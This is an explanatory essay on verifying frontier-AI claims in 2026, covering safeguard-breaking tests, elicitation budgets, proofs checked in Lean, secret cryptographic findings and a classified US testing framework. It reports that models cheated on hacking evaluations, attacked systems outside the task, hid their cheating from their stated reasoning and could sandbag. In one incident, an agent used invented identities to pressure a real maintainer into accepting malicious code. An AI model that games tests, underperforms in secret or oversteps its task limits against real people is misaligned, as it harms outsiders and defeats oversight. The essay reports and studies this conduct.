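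Still, seven hours of expert work would discourage many casual misusers, and UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer. The institute measured whether the model complied, but not whether a beginner could have carried out the instructions, which also affects how dangerous misuse is. Breaking the safeguards therefore refutes the claim that they will hold, but does not prove that a particular person could build a weapon.

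Progress on safeguards was uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were often much weaker outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much effort each company had put into its defenses.

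### How developers responded

Developers mostly responded by adding layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained models to reason about its safety rules before answering, and Anthropic added separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen. Companies also put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks quickly. These fixes work only for models that run on the developer's own servers.

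UK AISI argues that as AI gets cheaper, more groups will be able to build a model with any given dangerous ability, and some will not protect it. It claims only that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point when that ability becomes available without safeguards, giving governments and companies time to prepare. Measuring how long attacks take can at least partly support this claim.

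Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In July 2026 it said that it was developing a benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to measure the effects of a jailbreak and not just whether one is possible, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. This makes sense because a jailbreak that produces a mild insult is less harmful than one that produces a working attack. The change also suits Anthropic because testers keep breaking its safeguards. The partners would have to say in advance how much harm counts as failure to make a claim about a jailbreak's effects as easy to refute as a claim that no jailbreak is possible.

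### When a small budget hides an ability

Weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is, and UK AISI has measured one part of this problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. It also included the institute's hacking results for a partly different set of models.

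On FrontierMath, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, raising it from 64,000 to five million tokens added 11.9 points. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure came from only 12 problems. Extra tokens made almost no difference on two other benchmarks, one of programming tasks and one of medical conversations. Testers therefore cannot apply a standard correction to scores from small token budgets.

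To see whether a model had reached its limit, McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast its score was still rising at the largest budget:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

The result is the number of percentage points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. For example, a model that scores 58.5% with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million has a growth of 1.5/0.301, or about five points. Growth below one point counted as a plateau. On the institute's capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still above one point at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were above it at 100 million. So even with UK AISI's large token budgets, the scores are only lower bounds on what these models can do.

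A small token budget can also hide progress. Newer models made better use of extra tokens, solving harder tasks more consistently, so a fixed low limit understates their abilities more than those of older models.

Scores also depend on whether testers let models retry and tell them if each answer is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeatedly added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Such feedback is unrealistic for most exam questions, but an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, so providing it makes tests of hacking fairer.

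McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report scores across a range of budgets and compare models at the same budget. Testers also need to improve the software around the model. Two weeks of such work raised one model's success on a set of UK AISI's hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The institute develops these improvements on one set of tasks and tests them on another, because tuning the software on the test tasks would exaggerate the model's ability.

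UK AISI sometimes deliberately accepts a low estimate of models' hacking ability. To track progress, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens and measures the length of the hacking tasks, in human working time, that they complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a length. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. The trend remains useful for comparing models, but the tasks have become too easy to show the limits of the best models' ability.

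### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

Cheating can also make scores too high. CAISI had found cheating in its old transcripts, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported that all five models it had checked for cheating in hacking tests had tried it at least sometimes. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of its runs (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that were not part of the task. The institute reads transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating remains in its published scores.

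UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when the institute asked them about what they had done. The models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so a tester who relies on that reasoning will miss cases.

This weakens an earlier reassurance about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it can. Sandbagging could make a dangerous model look harmless. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an automated search for reasoning about underperforming in more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests. The search found none, although in a few cases a model noticed that it was in a test and acted differently.

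If those transcripts were independent and the search caught every instance of such reasoning, the rule of three would limit it to about 0.11% of runs, or 0.22% if the search caught only half. Both limits cover only sandbagging that a model puts into words. A model could have underperformed silently in any number of the 2,700 runs, just as other models later cheated silently.

Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. UK AISI used models told to sandbag as positive controls to test its detectors. One kind of detector reads a model's answers and written reasoning. The other, called a *probe*, is a small program that looks for signs of deception in the numbers inside the model as it runs. On small models, probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the text-based detectors became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a more complex task with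 tools, both kinds became less accurate. One likely reason is that models make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks, and these are hard to tell from deliberate failures.

Even these controls may be too easy. The institute found sandbagging harder to detect in models it had trained to imitate weaker ones than in models it had only told to underperform. A detector that catches models told to underperform could therefore miss one that learned to do so in training.

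Testers can also try to keep a model from recognizing a test, but this is difficult. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, its staff ran an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### The incident of July 2026

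Evaluation awareness can make alarming results harder to interpret, as well as reassuring ones. In late July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. To measure the models' full ability, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took actions against real people and organizations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and the other two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

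In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but wrote that several attempts had nearly succeeded.

The institute counted nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 did something of this kind. That is not a reliable rate, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort and some agents built on what an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a configuration error had also made the task appear unsolvable within its intended limits. But agents in other runs went outside the limits even with correct instructions.

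UK AISI said that its evidence was mixed on whether the model understood that the maintainer was a real person. The result is much more worrying if it did, because a model that took the maintainer for a character in an exercise might behave better with people it knew to be real. In either case, the incident refuted one of UK AISI's own assumptions. The institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

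The institute stopped its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. These changes were sensible, but a model tested without the full internet access an attacker has may look less capable than it is. Simulations avoid the danger to outsiders, and in September the institute used them to show that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than OpenAI's earlier models. However, a model is more likely to notice that a setting is artificial when the simulation is less realistic.

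### The same test in different laboratories

If several governments' testers get the same result, it is less likely to be due to one tester's mistake. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI. In an international exercise in July 2025, government institutes worked together on testing AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information, with the aim of improving their methods. The institutes have since met to agree on best practice, most recently in Seoul in July 2026.

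The clearest evidence on whether testers agree is still the ExploitBench scores that the American and Japanese institutes measured separately. The scores nearly matched for GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, but were further apart for the private Claude Opus 4.8. Wrong settings at first ruined the Japanese result for GLM-5.3. Laboratories can therefore get similar scores if they test the same model with the same settings, but the developer of a private model decides which version each laboratory gets.

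Nobody has published a similar comparison for attacks on safeguards, and the network's best-practice document does not cover that kind of testing. The seven hours UK AISI reported depended on the skill of its experts. Another institute might have needed two hours or thirty for the same system, and a developer could quote whichever figure it preferred.

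## AI-made proofs and the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

Claims about AI-made proofs should be unusually easy for outsiders to check, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who reads it, whereas the time it takes to defeat a model's safeguards depends on who is trying. But developers usually claim more than correctness. They may also claim that a result is new or that the model worked without help, and a reader can't settle either point from the proof alone.

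### Two claims from 2025

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website cataloging these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom had marked the problems as open because he knew of no published solutions. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

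The mistake was calling the problems "previously unsolved", which anyone could refute by opening the papers GPT-5 had found. Checking the mathematics would not have exposed it. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicized the results, said afterwards that finding such papers was still useful because the literature is hard to search. That is true, but it is a much smaller claim than having solved open problems.

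Three months earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students with six problems worth seven points each. Each company's model solved five problems and scored 35 points, the cutoff for gold. The contest coordinators who mark the students' papers graded Google DeepMind's answers by the same criteria. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's answers, and they had to agree on every score.

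The coordinators' grade is better evidence because they worked for the contest and knew its marking scheme. This matters because the scores were at the gold cutoff, so losing one point would have meant silver. But both companies published their models' proofs, so other mathematicians could look for gaps in either set. Gregor Dolinar, the contest's president, cautioned that the organizers could not verify how much computing power the models had used or whether people had helped them, and this applied to Google DeepMind's official score as well.

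### Two theorems from 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which a player gives each point of a network one of k colors. Each link has a rule that pairs every color at one end with exactly one color at the other. If some coloring satisfies all the rules, the player can easily find it by picking a color for one point, following the links to work out the rest, and trying another starting color if the rules conflict.

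The conjecture concerns puzzles in which no coloring need satisfy every rule. Take any two small positive numbers, ε and δ. With enough colors, according to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish

- a puzzle in which some coloring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules, from
- a puzzle in which no coloring satisfies more than a share δ.

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe no such method exists. They had already worked out what the conjecture would imply. For example, an algorithm from the 1990s divides a network into two parts and cuts at least 87.8% as many links as the best possible division would. Guaranteeing any higher share has now been proved NP-hard.

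In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Her judgment bears on whether the model had merely found somebody else's solution, the question Weil got wrong.

OpenAI's other theorem concerns how quickly two square matrices, or tables of numbers, can be multiplied. The method taught in schools multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces the count to about n^2.81, where the exponent is log₂ 7. Later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that the best possible exponent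 is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, but the exponent leaves out constant factors that may make such a method useless in practice.

According to this theorem, a method with exponent 9/4 exists, and no method has a lower exponent. Unlike a test, a proof can establish the second claim, because it covers every possible method by argument instead of trying them one at a time.

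The evidence for the two halves differs. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that OpenAI published the faster method in October and that outside researchers have since re-proved it. OpenAI's November paper added the proof that nothing faster exists, and the company formalized the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. It had also released a Lean version of the Unique Games proof.

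### What Lean checks and what people must check

A proof reaches Lean in several steps:

1. Someone writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's programming language.
2. A person or an AI model writes the proof, often calling on automated routines to fill in small steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its *kernel*, a fairly small program. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. It does not rely on the model or the routines having been right.
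4. A reader asks Lean to list the axioms that the theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean uses only three standard ones. If the author skipped a step with the placeholder `sorry`, or added a convenient assumption, it appears in this list.

Anyone with the files can repeat the check. The kernel could have a bug, but a skeptic can run the proof through a second, independently written checker.

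Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one people care about. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem is whether certain sums of powers produce every whole number beyond some point. Erdős had posed it in more than one form, and Aristotle proved an easier form, which allows the number 1 as one of the powers. The proof was valid, but it did not answer the harder question that Erdős and three colleagues had asked in a 1996 paper.

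A small omission in a formal definition could make even the Unique Games Conjecture trivial to prove. To prove a problem NP-hard, a mathematician shows how to quickly translate any puzzle of a known hard type into it. If the formal definition left out "quickly", the translator could solve the original puzzle, however long that took, and output one of two ready-made games depending on the answer. Lean would accept this as a proof of the theorem as written. Reviewers therefore have to read the theorem and every definition it uses, down to Lean's own conventions, such as the rule that dividing by zero gives zero. This is far less work than reading the whole proof.

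They also have to find out which claims the authors formalized. The Lean check of the matrix result covers the exponent but not any claim about how fast the method runs on a real computer.

The outside re-proof guards against a different error than Lean does. Researchers who prove a theorem again in ordinary mathematics have to understand the claim and state it themselves, so they would probably notice if it were trivial or differed from the one advertised. They are more likely than Lean to miss a gap in a long argument. For the faster method, a misunderstanding of the claim would have gone unnoticed only if OpenAI and the outside researchers had both shared it.

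### What a correct proof leaves untested

Lean checks whether a theorem follows from the axioms, not who thought of the proof, so it would have accepted a formal version of any of the correct solutions that GPT-5 found in old papers.

No one can tell from a proof how often the model failed. Suppose a developer tries a model on 1,000 open problems and it solves five. The success rate is 0.5%, but the five proofs would look the same if the developer had tried only those five and the rate were 100%. A proof also doesn't show how much computing the model used, just as o3's score on FrontierMath didn't. It doesn't show how much people helped either, which could range from choosing the problem to suggesting the central idea.

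Developers could make such claims testable by publishing every prompt and the number of attempts, and by letting an outsider rerun the model without internet access. The outsider would need the original model, since a later one may have been trained on the published proof. Testing models on new problems, as First Proof does, avoids this difficulty, but success on those problems would not show that the model had proved the Unique Games Conjecture unaided.

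None of this makes the theorems less certain. Whoever contributed the ideas, mathematicians can use the results.

### The announcement of December 5

When a result is secret, outsiders can't check even the mathematics. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, in recent months, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, were not an immediate threat to the public, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

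A working attack would prove that a weakness exists. The reassurances are harder to establish, because even full disclosure could not prove that the newer standards have no similar flaw. The companies defended their research by arguing that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Mayo's severe tests follow the same logic, but outsiders cannot judge how severe an attempt was without knowing something about it.

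Anthropic had published a different result five days earlier, a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind the new standards. Independent cryptographers examined it and concluded within days that it was not practical, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026). Nobody outside a small group could examine the secret findings.

The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects classified networks, issued a statement with two other US agencies. It acknowledged that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they had reached this assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so it was not fully independent. The same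 day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Eight technology companies backed the call, including Cloudflare, whose chief executive said the company had received a briefing.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further on December 3, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse said that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use, and that the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. He referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery. Martin's account does not establish whether British experts checked the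 mathematics themselves, so Whitehouse's statement may be a second expert opinion or may mostly pass on the American one.

NIST, which sets the civilian standards, added little. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's December 3 statement expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards but seemed to address only Anthropic's published work.

### What the public can infer

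The NSA's technical guidance offers the best public clues about the discovery. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that it probably weakens elliptic curve cryptography with 256-bit keys, which secures much of the web. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. It did not flag RSA, the other main older system, and it accepted RSA or P-384 as a stopgap. Valsorda also reasons that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would not be so urgent without a leap in quantum hardware, and the agencies reported none.

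This is a reasonable inference but not confirmation. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so leaving one out does not imply that it is insecure. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involves quantum computers. Cloudflare's chief executive first advised people to assume that RSA was affected too, then told them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, describes this as walking back the warning. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the findings did not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

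Even a correct guess about the algorithm would not reveal the size of the weakness. Cryptographers call a system "broken" if it is weaker than they had believed, even if nobody can afford to attack it. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, repeats an unconfirmed rumor that the strength of an N-bit elliptic curve key has fallen from N/2 bits to N/3. For a 256-bit key, that would be a drop from 128 bits to about 85. Because each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, the drop would reduce that work by a factor of trillions. Cook still estimates that the attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion, which would fit with Whitehouse's remark that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

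The companies' behavior is also evidence. They have brought forward the switch of their systems to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is an expensive change to make for a weakness they don't believe in. Two separate discoveries are better evidence than one, though the companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness.

### Checking the claim without publishing the attack

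The easiest step would be a *sealed commitment*. Each company would write down its attack, add a long random string, and put the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. It would publish the fingerprint now and the file after most systems had switched. Anyone could then recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the company had not changed the file to improve its claim. Until the file came out, though, the public would learn nothing about whether the attack works. Outsiders would also have to trust that the hash function was not among the unnamed weak algorithms.

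A challenge would test the attack itself. Testers could use public random numbers to generate a public key whose private key nobody knew, including them. If the company found the private key, anyone could check it in a fraction of a second, and a lucky guess would be practically impossible. The attack might take too much computation to run on a key of normal size, but a smaller key could still be informative. If the rumor that Cook describes were true, a 150-bit key would take about 2^50 steps to break instead of 2^75, roughly 33 million times fewer. Success would be strong evidence of a new method, but it wouldn't prove that the method works equally well on larger keys.

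The drawback is that a public challenge reveals which system is weak. Google faced a similar problem in March 2026 when it announced that a quantum computer with 1,175 logical qubits could break a form of elliptic curve cryptography. Experts had thought that at least 20 times as many were necessary. Google published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which is designed to convince others that a claim is true without revealing the method. Bischoff recounts in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by Keegan Ryan soon used the same proof system to prove false claims, including that the attack needed none of the logical operations it depends on. Google corrected the flaw in April, but the attack algorithm had stayed secret for only a few days.

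In principle, Anthropic or OpenAI could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a Lean-checked proof of how fast its attack runs. It would still have to publish the theorem being proved, which would name the algorithm. The method would fail if the attack relied on unproved assumptions that work in practice, because Lean would have no complete proof to check.

A panel of cleared experts could examine the attack without making even the algorithm public. Its members could read the argument, set their own challenges in private, and publish only whether the weakness is real and how urgent it is. The National Academy of Sciences committee did something similar in the AD-X2 affair, though without the secrecy. Some members could come from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which well-known academic cryptographers formed in November to advise on how to disclose such weaknesses. *Cryptography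 researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that one of the group's members, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, had warned that some of the rumors about AI and encryption were "flat out wrong".

The public would have to trust such a panel, so the terms its members worked under would matter as much as their expertise. Soghoian understands that the people who know about the discoveries are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. Panel members under the same terms could confirm what the government had announced but could hardly dispute it. Before seeing the attack, they would need a written right to publish their verdict, even a negative one.

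## The classified US testing framework of 2026

The US government moved much of its AI testing out of public view six months before the cryptography announcement. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required security agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The administration then wrote a voluntary framework for testing models before release, finished it by August 1 and declined to publish it. The public therefore can't tell how severely the government tests developers' newest models, or whether it tests them much at all.

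### Two directors in three months

In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, and replaced him within days with Chris Fall. The department gave almost no reason. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to the Washington Post, as summarized by MeriTalk, the White House had realized that Burns used to work for Anthropic, which the administration was already fighting over military use of its models. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, put Burns's tenure at four days and said many people blamed that hostility for the removal (Khanna, 2026). Unlike Allen Astin, who temporarily lost his job over a test result in 1953,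 Burns was almost certainly not removed for that reason.

Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

By then the government had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls the center tiny and says some staff have left. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

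Meanwhile, CAISI was gaining access to more models. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test theirs, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that those two agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI had therefore published its results by choice, and officials could stop publication without breaching those agreements.

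### What the order sets up

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the process only in outline:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. The decision depends on whether the model's hacking ability reaches a threshold set through the classified benchmarks.
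3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to the partners, though reporters have mostly described them as ending at its public release. If partners had the model two weeks before everyone else, the government could have it about six weeks before the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says an earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days.

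The Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, share responsibility for the benchmarks and the framework. They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but the order gives CAISI no role of its own. According to the Journal's sources, some officials complained that a new group was getting work that CAISI already did.

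The benchmarks cover "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not require anyone to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon or is likely to escape its developer's control. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent advice on pathogens could fall below the threshold. The framework may cover more than the order requires, but the government hasn't said so.

A high score carries no formal penalty, and the order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license or permit. But a high score makes a model "covered", which can lead to early government access, so a developer that wants to avoid delay benefits if its model looks weak. Poor elicitation and sandbagging are therefore bigger risks here than contamination. A developer that knew the tasks could even train a model to fail or refuse them while leaving its general hacking ability intact.

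The government has not published the benchmark tasks, the threshold, the framework's text or any results. It also has not named the participating companies or the trusted partners. It is unknown whether the testers get the kind of access that UK AISI considers necessary, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

### Export controls and a delayed launch

Events in June gave companies some idea of what a bad result might lead to. On June 12, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, for partners whose names it had shared with the government. Semafor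 reported that the White House had asked for this restriction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The general release came on July 9, the day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these two cases show the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so it would have found the request hard to refuse. The argument is persuasive about pressure, including in any later request, but less convincing about the framework itself, which officials had not finished when both episodes began. The think tank also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

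Outsiders cannot tell from either episode which test result, if any, prompted the government to act. A company that loses sales over a secret finding may not be able to repeat the test or show that it was faulty. Jess Ritchie, the seller of AD-X2, at least took part in the test of his product.

### Why CAISI's reports on Chinese models still appeared

The Journal reported on June 9, according to Gizmodo's summary, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. Under the reported pause, CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. However, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, and it and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23.

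The most likely explanation is that the pause applied to the American models that developers share with CAISI before release, and not to Chinese models. Officials may instead have made an exception under pressure. On June 30, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", and particularly praised its work on Chinese models (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The GLM-5.2 assessment came out about two weeks later, which may be a coincidence. The instruction to pause isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

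The reports on Chinese models had become narrower, however. In August, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in these models.

As far as the public record shows, CAISI has published no full report on a leading American model since the pause began. In November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research". That seems slightly too strong, since Japanese coverage of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, cites a CAISI score.

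American models' scores still appear in the reports on Chinese models, for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, includes Claude Opus 4.8's score on ExploitBench. The government would presumably have removed such scores if it thought they were dangerous in themselves.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 3, the White House said it had met its deadline, but did not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order had classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework. Asked about publication, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Uninvited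 companies learned nothing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on September 1. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group acted because it believed the executive branch was deciding which companies could release their products, and which customers could have them, without Congress or outside experts. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right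 also asked for the framework to be published.

The government first responded with 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, an AI critic who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the program. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it refused despite the September agreement.

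The refusal came with an index, which is more informative than the government may have intended. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes its contents:

- The framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31.
- The only record the government cites on legal authority is a seven-page draft of the executive order from May 24, nine days before Trump signed it.
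- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it derived the partners from confidential customer lists.

The dates suggest officials were already treating at least one model as covered five weeks before the framework was complete. The first message is from the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, so it may well be about that model. The mention of customer lists suggests the partners were mostly the developers' existing business customers. Independent testers would not normally be on such a list.

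The government's legal position is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information, and said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage". Perhaps the official was imprecise, or the government classified the document later. The government also relied on exemptions for internal deliberations and for information protected by a 2015 cybersecurity law. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November.

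### American testers first

Until October, the administration also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let its own agencies test new models before UK AISI did. This request follows from the order, which gives the US government access to a covered model before "other trusted partners". A foreign institute would therefore have to wait even if it qualified as a partner. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), this was still unclear in October.

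The request seems to have had little lasting effect. UK AISI published a finding about GPT-6 Astra in September, during the dispute. Had the request stood, the public would have lost its main government source of early results on American models, because CAISI had paused its own reports on them. British tests could still have refuted a developer's claims after release, but by then customers and attackers would have had the model.

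### The case for secret tests

Some test material is dangerous to publish. A good hacking test may contain weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, and a good biological test includes correct answers to questions a weapon maker might ask.

Publication also exposes the tasks to contamination. In this case, keeping the threshold secret helps too. Suppose a model's true ability is above the threshold, but it has a one-in-five chance of scoring below it on any one test. A developer who could submit five slightly different versions, with independent results, would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting at least one below the threshold. To exploit this, the developer would need to know the threshold, or at least learn after each test which side of it the model was on.

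Confidentiality also persuades companies to take part, as it does in QBI, and a voluntary program depends on their goodwill.

These are good reasons to hide tasks, and fairly good ones to hide scores before release. They are weaker once the model is on sale, because attackers can try it themselves. They give the least support to hiding the framework. Under the order, the framework should cover confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property. Some details of how the government guards a model could help a thief, but the government could black those out and publish the rest. It said in its letter that none of the 60 pages contained anything it could reasonably separate and release.

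### What the public loses

Outsiders cannot use classified test results to correct a developer's public claims. UK AISI's published scores helped them judge how much more capable Mythos Preview was than earlier models. The NSA may have better measurements of the same model, but a hospital deciding how fast to improve its defenses cannot use them.

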